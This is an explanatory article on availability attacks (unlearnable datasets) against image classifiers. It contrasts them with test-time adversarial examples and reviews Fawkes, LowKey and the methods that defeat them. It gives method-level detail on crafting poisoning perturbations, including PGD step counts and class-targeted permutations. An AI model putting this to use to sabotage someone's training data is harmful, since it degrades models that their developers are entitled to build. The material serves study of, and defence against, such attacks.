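# Unlearnable images and adversarial examples: how poisoning a classifier's training data differs from attacking it at test time

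## Changing test images and changing training images: the basics

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Someone who wants it to fail can alter pictures either after or before it is trained. After training, they can alter a picture the classifier has to label, so slightly that any human would still name the object correctly, but the classifier gets it wrong. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Before training, they can alter the pictures that somebody else will train on, so that classifiers trained on them do badly on ordinary, unaltered pictures. This is called an availability attack, and a training set altered this way, with its correct labels kept, is called an unlearnable dataset.

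### Training a classifier

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A neural network turns this list into one probability per class through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the network's parameters, usually written $\theta$.

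Training is a search for parameters that give the correct label a high probability. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures the network's error on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that puts 90% on "frog" for a picture of a frog has a loss of 0.11; at 10% the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss:

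$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice the program averages the gradient over a small batch of images, takes a step, moves on to the next batch, and goes through the whole training set many times.

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will label new ones. Researchers therefore keep a test set out of training and count how many of its images the network labels correctly. That count is a fair forecast of later performance only if the training images, test images and later images all come from the same source. An unlearnable dataset breaks this condition because its training images carry a perturbation that the test images lack, as *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out for one form of the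 attack.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 95.2% with ordinary training.

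ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs, with 732 to 1,300 in each class, according to its official page. Hugging Face's copy, *imagenet 1k*, lists 1,000 classes. Many experiments on availability attacks use only part of ImageNet, so a paper that names it may not have used the whole collection. Huang and colleagues used the first 100 classes, and for one of their two forms of noise they used only a fifth of the images in those classes.

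### Adversarial examples and one step of PGD

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took images that a trained network labelled correctly and searched for a very small change that would produce a different label, and they found one for every image they tried. In one set, AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly legible still left about half the answers correct, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correct. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change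 to a real one.

A "small" change is usually defined by a cap on the change to each colour value separately, called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. In symbols, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and the left-hand side is the largest of them, ignoring sign. The usual budget is 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues take this figure from earlier work that found such changes imperceptible to people. The cap is only a convenient stand-in for visual similarity, and Mądry and colleagues, who also use it, call for better measures.

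Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why such small changes are enough using a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the total rises by about 96 times the average weight size, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

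In a deep network the right direction for each value comes from a gradient, this time with respect to the image. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and asks how the loss would change if each colour value went up. Goodfellow and colleagues take a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the signs of that gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made their standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

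$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \right) \right)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original image back to the edge of the budget. (Despite the name, the loss goes up; the descent is on its negative.)

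On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues use a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, both in brightness levels. With these settings, a pixel whose red value is 120 may end up with a red value anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient entry for that value is +0.0004, more red means more loss. The sign is +1, so the step raises the value by 2, to 122. That is within the budget, so the projection doesn't change it. On the scale from 0 to 1 that most code uses, the value has gone from 0.471 to 0.478.

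The other 3,071 values change in the same step, nearly all of them up or down by 2. The program then computes the gradient again, since some signs may have flipped. If the gradient for the red value stays positive, that value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues run 20 such steps, starting from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image.

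These attacks require the network's parameters $\theta$. An attacker without access to them can run PGD on another network and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer in this way between six small classifiers of handwritten digits. Depending on the pair, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one classifier also fooled the other.

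### Availability attacks

In an availability attack, a poisoner perturbs the training images, within a budget and without changing the labels, and a trainer then trains a new classifier on them. The poisoner leaves the test images unaltered and tries to minimize clean test accuracy, the share of those images that the classifier gets right.

The missing-parameter problem is therefore worst for the poisoner. The trainer's $\theta$ does not exist yet, and it will depend on the perturbed images themselves. The poisoner has to compute the perturbations on a stand-in, the surrogate model, and rely on them to work for whatever network the trainer chooses. It is also not obvious whether to raise or lower the loss. Huang and colleagues lower it, using the PGD step above with a minus sign in place of the plus.

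*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes availability attacks from two other kinds of attack on training data. A backdoor leaves the classifier accurate on ordinary images but makes it misclassify images that carry the attacker's trigger pattern. Targeted poisoning aims to cause a mistake on one or a few chosen test images and doesn't need to reduce accuracy elsewhere.

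The noise comes in two forms. Sample-wise noise gives each training image its own perturbation, $x'_i = x_i + \delta_i$. Class-wise noise gives every image of a class the same one, $x'_i = x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. For CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 perturbations for sample-wise noise and ten for class-wise noise. Class-wise noise takes less computation, and a poisoner can add it to new photographs without computing anything further. It is also easier to expose, because Yu and colleagues warn that a single leaked image can let the trainer strip the noise from every image that shares it. A trainer with a clean copy of one image can find the noise by subtracting that copy from the poisoned version, then subtract the noise from the other images.

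### Where the attack came from

Research on poisoning predates the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked an older kind of classifier, which separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. They added a new training point rather than perturbing existing data. They copied a real example, switched its label, and moved the copy step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error on held-out data. The method works because a support vector machine's solution changes smoothly as one training point moves, so the attacker can calculate the effect of retraining.

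In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one point to the training set raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set had only 100 images, so a single point could have a large effect. Two years later, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) covered both this attack and evasion, the older name for attacks at test time. It made the distinction still used today, that a poisoning attacker does not change the test data.

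Deep networks were harder to poison because no formula gives the effect of retraining one. Huang and colleagues report that earlier poisons lowered the accuracy of deep networks only slightly. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) lowered it much more. Earlier attacks had added a few bad points to the training data, but they altered every training image slightly, using perturbations produced by a second network. They called the result a "training time analogy of adversarial examples". With a perturbation budget of 0.032, about 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77%.

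The drop in accuracy does not seem to depend on using a small network with a poor baseline of 77%. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) later used the same method to perturb the training images for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Its accuracy was 31.10%, compared with 94.56% when trained on clean data. The ImageNet experiment by Feng and colleagues is much weaker evidence because it used only two classes (bulbuls and jellyfish) and 100 test images.

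Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" in 2021. Their sample-wise noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%, and their class-wise noise reduced it from 94.95% to 16.42%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, date the idea from this paper. That is a little unfair to Feng and colleagues, who had already perturbed whole training sets and had suggested a protective use for an owner who must release data for peer assessment but does not want the recipient to build a good model from them. Huang and colleagues added a different method for generating the noise and a name that others adopted.

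### Two uses and a muddle of names

Other names include "delusive attacks", "perturbative availability poisons" and "generalization attacks", the last after a method that Yu and colleagues list among the main ones. "Availability" refers to the data, which the attack makes unavailable in the sense that learning algorithms can get nothing useful out of them. Some authors also use "availability attack" for injected points like those of Biggio and colleagues, so Yu and colleagues specify "clean-label" attacks when they mean small perturbations to correctly labelled images.

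The technique has two uses, which causes part of the confusion. One is protection against scraping, the automated mass copying of pictures from the web. Yu and colleagues mention a company that used more than three billion face images to build commercial face recognition without asking the people in them. A person could perturb photographs before posting them, or, as Fowl and colleagues suggest, a social media company could do it for all its users and keep a competitive advantage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that lawsuits over scraped images come after the misuse, whereas an owner can perturb a picture before releasing it.

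The other use is sabotage, in which someone who supplies or can alter a training set degrades a model that its developer had the right to build. The pixel changes are computed the same way in both cases, and Li and colleagues treat intent as the main difference between unlearnable data and this kind of poisoning. They concede that the same methods could serve anti-competitive or malicious ends.

Authors disagree about which side to call the attacker. Huang and colleagues call the person who perturbs the images the "defender". Fowl and colleagues call that person the poisoner, "sometimes called the attacker", and call the other side the victim. Yu and colleagues call the party that trains the model the "adversarial learner". Zhang and colleagues call the person who perturbs the images the "protector" and the person who runs the unwanted model the "adversary", and acknowledge that this reverses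 the classical usage. A new "defence" may therefore be a stronger perturbation for photographers or a way for trainers to remove one. "Poisoner" and "trainer" describe what each party does without implying who is in the right.

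## Specify who can change which images, and when

An accuracy figure for an availability attack means little without a threat model that specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and whose images the classifier must misclassify. On most of these points, a poisoner is at a disadvantage compared with someone who attacks a trained classifier.

| | Test-time attack | Availability attack |
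|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image that the classifier has to label | Training images, with their correct labels kept |
| When | After training | Before training, often before the trainer has collected the data |
| What the attacker knows of the model | Its parameters, or at least a similar network to practise on | Nothing certain, because the model does not exist yet |
| Whose images must fail | The attacker's own altered images | Unaltered images that the poisoner may never see |
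| How much data the attacker must touch | One image at a time | Usually the whole training set, or every image of one class |
| Who moves last | The attacker | The trainer |

Photographers who perturb their holiday pictures before posting them can't control the picture a security camera takes next year. They therefore need an attack that changes only the training data, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning, calls a "training-only" attack.

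### The two objectives

The test-time attacker's problem fits on one line:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

As before, $\delta$ is the list of changes to the image $x$, $\epsilon$ is the budget, and $L$ is the loss on the correct label $y$. The network is already trained and its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so the only unknowns are the entries of $\delta$ (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). PGD finds good values for them in a few dozen steps.

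The poisoner's problem has two levels, because the trainer has a problem to solve as well. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it, with the notation adapted:

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ L(\theta(\delta), x, y) \big] \quad \text{with every } \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

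The lower line describes the trainer, who has $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Each image carries its own perturbation $\delta_i$, and the trainer looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss on these perturbed images. $\arg\min$ is the set of parameter values that reach this minimum, and $\in$ means "one of", since several may tie. The result is written $\theta(\delta)$ because it depends on all the perturbations together.

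The upper line describes the poisoner. $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of ordinary images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images drawn from it. The test images are unaltered, so $x$ appears here without $\delta$. The perturbations can raise the loss only by changing the parameters the trainer learns.

For CIFAR-10 the poisoner has 50,000 times 3,072 unknowns, about 154 million, but computing the gradient is a bigger difficulty than the number of unknowns. To improve a perturbation by gradient steps, the poisoner must know how changing one colour value in one training image would change the trained parameters. A support vector machine has a formula for this, but a neural network does not, so the poisoner would have to differentiate through the entire training run. A run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images makes about 39,000 parameter updates. Differentiating through all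 of them gives a single gradient, which allows one small step, and then the network has to be trained again from the start. Fowl and colleagues take 250 steps in their method, which needs much less computation. Taking 250 steps on the exact objective would require 250 complete training runs.

Even that would answer the question for only one network, one random starting point and one order of batches, and the trainer will use others. A real training run also stops at a low loss rather than at the minimum in the lower line, and different runs end with different weights.

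Poisoners therefore approximate the two-level problem. Fowl and colleagues report that the earlier idea of replacing the training run with a few update steps does not work against deep networks, and that influence functions, which estimate each training image's effect on the finished model, are brittle on such networks. Their own approximation drops the lower line. They take a network already trained on clean data, hold its parameters fixed, and perturb every training image to raise the network's loss on it. This amounts to solving the test-time objective $n$ times, and it is far from obvious that a solution to it also solves the two-level problem.

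### A constructed example with two measurements

This constructed example is simple enough to solve both levels exactly. Each "image" consists of two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first, $x_1$, averages +2 in ships and −2 in frogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second, $x_2$, averages 0 in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it carries no information about the label. Within each class, the noise in both measurements is normally distributed. The classes are equally common, and the trainer has unlimited images. The trainer fits the best linear rule, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the image as a ship if the total is positive.

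On clean data, the best rule is to ignore $x_2$ and predict "ship" whenever $x_1$ is above zero. This rule misclassifies a ship only when the noise is below −2, so its accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

**(a) The attacker shifts $x_1$ by 1.5 towards the other class.** Ships now average +0.5 and frogs −0.5, and the deployed model's accuracy on the shifted images falls to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%. If the attacker uses the same shift to poison the training data, ships are still mostly above zero and frogs mostly below it, so the trainer learns the same rule as before, which still scores 97.7% on clean images.

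**(b) Shifting $x_1$ by 3** moves the ships' average to −1 and the frogs' to +1. The deployed model gets $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%, of the shifted images right. Retraining on them produces the reverse rule, "negative means ship", which gets $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, of clean images right. Retraining reverses the rule for every shift above 2, the point where the classes overlap completely, but for none below it.

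**(c) Shift $x_2$ by +0.5 in ships and −0.5 in frogs.** The deployed model doesn't use $x_2$, so it still scores 97.7%. For a new model trained on the shifted images, however, $x_2$ separates the classes better than $x_1$. The best linear rule weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives $2/1 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $0.5/0.0025 = 200$ for $x_2$. Training accuracy is practically 100%. On clean ships, $x_1$ adds 4 to the total on average, while $x_2$ adds only noise, with a standard deviation of 10 after weighting. With the noise from $x_1$ included, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 100} \approx 10.2$, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(4/10.2)$, or about 65%.

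| Shift | Deployed model on shifted images | Retrained model on its own training images | Retrained model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| (a) $x_1$ by 1.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| (b) $x_1$ by 3 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| (c) $x_2$ by 0.5 | 97.7% | almost 100% | about 65% |

The three shifts differ in size, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. A fairer comparison gives each method the same perturbation budget of 0.5. A shift of that size in $x_1$ lowers the deployed model's accuracy only to 93.3% and has no effect on a retrained model. The same shift in $x_2$ lowers the retrained model's accuracy by a third. The shift in $x_2$ is the smallest of the three in absolute size, which is what a perturbation budget limits, but it is ten times the ordinary variation in $x_2$.

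Fooling a deployed model is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for poisoning a new one. Cases (a) and (b) use the same method and differ only in the size of the shift, which determines whether the method completely fails or succeeds. Someone who tested the perturbation in (c) on an existing classifier would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

The trainer's own accuracy figures can also be misleading. In (a), a training accuracy of 69% would make the trainer suspicious. In (c), the trainer sees a nearly perfect score, and would see another on a validation set split off from the same perturbed images. Fowl and colleagues found that real networks fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly but failed on the clean originals.

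### One person's photographs or the whole training set

In the two-level objective, the poisoner chooses all $n$ perturbations. Huang and colleagues assume a much less capable poisoner, one that controls only its own images, does not have the rest of the training set, cannot interfere with training, and cannot change its images after releasing them.

Someone with so little control should aim for high loss on one class rather than on all ordinary images, because the trainer can learn the other classes from other people's data. In the formula, $\mathcal{D}$ then covers only the ordinary images of that class, such as all future photographs of one person.

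Huang and colleagues tried this on WebFace, a collection of face photographs. They perturbed the training pictures of 50 people and left the other 10,525 people's pictures unchanged. They computed the noise with the help of pictures of 100 people from a different collection, since a private user would not have the trainer's data. The network trained on the WebFace pictures recognized the 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, they perturbed only the birds. The network then mislabelled most clean birds, especially with class-wise noise, and did about as well as before on the other nine classes.

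Face verification still worked well on the 50 protected people, though somewhat worse than on others. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, so it does not need to have learned that person as a class, and the network had learned how to compare faces from the remaining 10,525 people. Verification failed only when Huang and colleagues perturbed the entire collection. Its score was then 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9975 after training on clean data.

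Huang and colleagues' best-known results also don't match their stated threat model. They got CIFAR-10 accuracies below 20% by perturbing the whole training set, and they also used the whole set to compute the sample-wise noise. A poisoner who controls only their own images could not do either.

Fowl and colleagues assume that the poisoner controls the whole training set from the start, as the social media company in their example would. The poisoner also needs a network trained on clean data to compute the perturbations, and a private person might not have one. Fowl and colleagues argue that their method suits a platform better than that of Huang and colleagues, because a fixed network can process each upload as it arrives, whereas the older method updates the network and noise together and needs all the images at once.

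In *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) are sceptical of attacks on the training of a face recognition network. Most of these attacks require control of much of the training data, which individuals do not have, and an operator who notices the perturbation can discard the data and use another source. A usable threat model should therefore state what share of the training set the poisoner perturbs, and what share of the class they want to protect. In the WebFace test, these were about 0.5% of the people and 100% of each protected person's training pictures. Huang and colleagues' result is reported in the survey as a 16% reduction in accuracy on protected classes, but accuracy fell to 16%, which is a much larger effect.

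### The order of moves

A test-time attacker whose first attempt fails can change the image and try again. Once a scraper has copied a poisoned photograph, the poisoner can no longer change the perturbation in that copy, and the trainer can take years to decide what to do with it.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, make this their central argument against such tools. They describe a game in which, each round, users perturb and post new pictures and the trainer collects them. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the old pictures stay as they were. Suppose that in 2026 the trainer finds a training method that withstands every perturbation used up to the end of 2023. It can then train only on pictures from before that date. A better perturbation released in 2025 doesn't protect people whose older pictures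 are already in the collection. Faces change slowly, and they cite evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize that person at 30, so the perturbation has to withstand every training method invented in the meantime.

The trainer also knows more than the users do. A tool for the general public has to be easy to obtain, so the trainer can get it too and run it on any photographs. Users usually can't see the trainer's model, and they never find out whether their perturbations worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider adding a secret random element to each user's perturbations, so that a model trained to resist one person's would not resist another's. Nobody had built such an attack when they wrote, and it would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits for better models.

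In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) had argued almost the opposite. They considered test-time attacks, such as printed glasses that make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, more fragile than poisoning, because these attacks need full access to the tracker's model and stop working when the tracker updates it. An update may well defeat an existing pair of glasses, but the wearer can have new ones made before walking past the next camera, whereas nobody can recall a photograph that a scraper has copied. Still, the wearer moves last only when the system's answer matters at the time, because an operator who stores the footage can run a later model on it.

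The order of moves disadvantages an owner more than it does a saboteur. An owner wants a photograph to stay useless for training as long as the face in it is recognizable. A saboteur who passes a perturbed dataset to a competitor may be satisfied if one model fails after release, even if the competitor then finds the cause and retrains the model.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Most of the evidence on this argument comes from two tools for protecting faces. A modern face recognition system runs each photograph through a feature extractor, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. The operator keeps a reference database of these lists, each with a name attached. To identify a new face, the system computes its list and finds the nearest one in the database.

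Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues released in July 2020, perturbs ("cloaks") a user's photographs before the user posts them. For each photograph $x$ it picks a picture $x_T$ of somebody quite different and solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T), \Phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta| < \rho$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ is a feature extractor (not the normal distribution above), Dist measures how far apart two lists of features are, and $\rho$ limits the visible change. The database then holds the user's name next to somebody else's features, so a clean photograph of the user has no match there. Shan and colleagues claimed at least 95% protection "regardless of how trackers train their models", meaning whether trackers build on an existing extractor or train one from scratch. They reported 100% protection against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

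In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) disputed the commercial results because the reference set in that test had only 50 images. Their tool alters a photograph so that its features, as computed by four extractors at once, move away from those of the original. It does this for both a sharp and a blurred version so that blurring does not remove the effect. They protected the reference photographs of 100 of 530 celebrities. Amazon's service named the right person in 93.7% of cases with clean reference photographs, 77.5% with Fawkes and 0.6% with LowKey. On Microsoft's service the figures were 90.5%, 74.2% and 0.1%.

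Both tools corrupt entries in the reference database but leave the feature extractor intact, so neither is strictly an availability attack. Wenger and colleagues distinguish them from the noise of Huang and colleagues on this basis. In both cases, though, users perturb their images first and the operator chooses the extractor later.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the original Fawkes (version 0.3), its April 2021 update (version 1.0), and LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and perturbed all of that person's training pictures, which made up 70% of the person's total. They then measured how often the system misidentified the person in the remaining, clean pictures, and averaged the results over 20 people. The tools worked when the system used an ordinary extractor called WebFace, with an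 error rate of 55–77% for protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

In the first experiment, the trainer had access to the tools, ran them on pictures of 265 of the celebrities, and trained the extractor further on both the original and perturbed versions, with the same name attached to each. The extractor then recognized protected users outside those 265 about as well as anybody else. This worked equally well when the trainer trained a classifier on top of the extractor instead of looking for the nearest match. A separate network learned to spot perturbed pictures with 99.8% accuracy for LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting. A trainer could use it to discard those pictures and keep any clean ones.

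The other experiments assumed a trainer who knows nothing about the tools and only switches to another extractor. Fawkes version 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on the extractor its makers had used as a surrogate. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked against several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, published in March 2021. LowKey defeated MagFace and all the older extractors, but it caused only a 16% error rate on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

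Switching to the better tool did not help earlier users. When half of a person's pictures carried version 0.3 and half version 1.0, the error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, down from 100%. Celeb1M handled the pictures with version 0.3 about as well as clean ones, and a system that looks for the nearest entry needs only one good picture of a person. For the same reason, a single unperturbed photograph online greatly weakened all the protection. Most people have one, and an operator can limit itself to pictures posted before the first such tool came out.

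These results are strong evidence that a trainer with access to the tool can defeat it, but weaker evidence that a trainer can do so just by waiting. Version 0.3 did not transfer even to extractors older than itself, so its failure was not due to the passing of time. MagFace appeared a month before version 1.0. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and it became both accurate and resistant only after Radiya-Dixit and colleagues blended the weights of the original and adapted models in a suitable proportion. Even then, its error rate of 16% was about twice the rate for clean pictures.

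Another experiment measures more directly how attacks hold up over time, although it concerns test-time attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples against four networks from 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on later ones. Accuracy fell from 76% to 8% on a network from December 2015, and from 83% to 57% on one from October 2020. The attack clearly weakened, but a loss of 26 percentage points is too large to call it nearly ineffective on later models, as they do. Even a gradual decline is a problem for a person who needs protection for decades.

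### What the makers of Fawkes replied

In 2020 the head of Clearview AI, a company that scraped billions of face pictures, suggested that it could use Fawkes to improve its own model. In the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of the tool's makers, replied that this was like adversarial training, "which does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company would not know which photographs were cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later avoided this problem by cloaking photographs themselves, so they knew which ones were cloaked. Their method was also easier than adversarial training because a published cloak stays the same, while the perturbations in adversarial training change along with the model.

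Zhao also expected that users' cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber their old, uncloaked ones, and that the cloaks would then take effect. Having more cloaked pictures may help against a classifier that learns from all of a person's pictures together, but it does not help against nearest-match systems, which can identify someone from one uncloaked picture.

By the end of 2021, Wenger and colleagues, who include Zhao and three others from the Fawkes team, had conceded much of this. They wrote that no existing tool gives strong protection against face recognition systems that keep improving. They accepted that an operator who keeps adapting may always, or eventually, defeat tools that corrupt the reference database. They still thought such tools promising in principle, if someone could corrupt *all* of a person's pictures consistently, and suggested that online platforms were better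 placed to do this than individuals. For lasting protection, they wanted perturbations with provable guarantees or methods that do not rely on misleading a network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues hoped legislation would protect people instead.

The threat model for an availability attack on published photographs has to assume that the trainer has the perturbation tool, can use networks developed after the poisoner computed the noise, and has access to any clean pictures already online. It should also state how long the protection has to last. A test against one network, trained in the usual way in the same month the noise was computed, covers only the easiest case.

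## Try ordinary adversarial examples as poisoned training data

In 2021, two groups ran ordinary PGD on every CIFAR-10 training image, using a fixed, already trained network as the surrogate, and reached opposite conclusions about whether this poisoned the data. Huang and colleagues found that new networks still learned from the images, so they chose to lower the loss instead of raising it. Fowl and colleagues found that the method beat every earlier poison they compared it with. It reduced their ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing. This result comes from a workshop paper earlier that year, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* by Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021).

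### Twenty steps or 250

The two set-ups have a lot in common, including the budget and the type of surrogate.

| | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 20 | 250 |
| Augmentation while computing the noise | None reported | Yes |
| Objective | Raise the loss on the correct label | The same, for the 6.25% result |
| Surrogate | ResNet-18, already trained | ResNet-18, trained for 40 passes over clean data |
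| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Which noise they report | Not stated | One of the better sets they made |
| Trainer's run | 60 passes | 100 passes |
| Result | A learning curve, with no figure given | 6.25% |

People training a classifier usually augment their images by randomly cropping and flipping them on each pass, which could spoil a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions. Fowl and colleagues therefore include similar random transformations in the attack. At each step, they transform the image, compute the loss on the result, and backpropagate the gradient through the transformation to the original pixels.

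Fowl and colleagues' appendix varies only the number of steps. A new ResNet-18 reached 16.53% accuracy with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. With Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, it reached 76.35%. The images therefore go from a weak poison to a strong one somewhere between one step and 50, but the appendix does not test 20. Going from 100 steps down to 50 raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. If the next halving raised it by twice as much, accuracy at 25 steps would be about 30%, and the noise would still be an effective poison.

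Augmentation seems to matter much less. Accuracy was 6.96% without it and 6.17% with it. This is the only comparison for a ResNet-18, and it used the SignAdam optimizer instead of plain PGD. It presumably also used 250 steps, so augmentation could still matter more in a short attack.

Fowl and colleagues also admit that this form of the attack depends heavily on its random starting point, and that some of the resulting datasets are much weaker poisons than others. They say they report one of the better ones, so 6.25% is close to a best case, and Huang and colleagues may have had an unlucky starting point. A platform could reasonably choose a strong version too, since it has the clean images and can test several versions before releasing any.

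In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) attribute the difference to the step count, but only in a sentence on related work, without an experiment. The appendix results make the step count the most likely main cause, but they don't prove it, because none of these three papers tests the 20-step attack with everything else held equal. A proper test would compare 20 and 250 steps, each with and without augmentation, and repeat each combination from several starting points.

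### Give each class its own wrong class

Fowl and colleagues have two versions of the attack. The untargeted version is the test-time objective applied to each training image, with the surrogate's parameters written $\theta^*$:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta^*, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Any wrong label will do. The class-targeted version picks the wrong label in advance:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta^*, x_i + \delta_i, g(y_i))$$

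Here $g$ is a permutation that maps every class to a different one, so no two classes share a target. PGD now steps down the gradient of the loss on the target label. Fowl and colleagues number the classes and target the one three places after the true class. On CIFAR-10 this pushes airplanes towards "cat", cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". The images keep their correct labels, so the training set contains airplanes labelled "airplane" that the surrogate classifies as cats.

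The choice hardly matters on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, but it matters a great deal on ImageNet. These are the clean test accuracies of a ResNet-18:

| | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 94.56% | 94.56% | 66.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 40.14% | 6.25% | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 23.79% | 7.25% | 3.57% | 1.45% |

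Fowl and colleagues attribute this to untargeted attacks pushing images into a fairly small number of classes. Suppose that pictures of twenty dog breeds are all pushed towards "husky", because that is the quickest way to raise the loss. The husky pattern then appears under twenty different labels and doesn't help a new network tell them apart, so the network still has to learn the features of the dogs themselves. Choosing targets by a permutation prevents this, because the husky pattern then appears under only one wrong label and predicts it perfectly. With ten classes, images are less able to crowd into a few of them, and a lucky starting point can spread the images out well enough.

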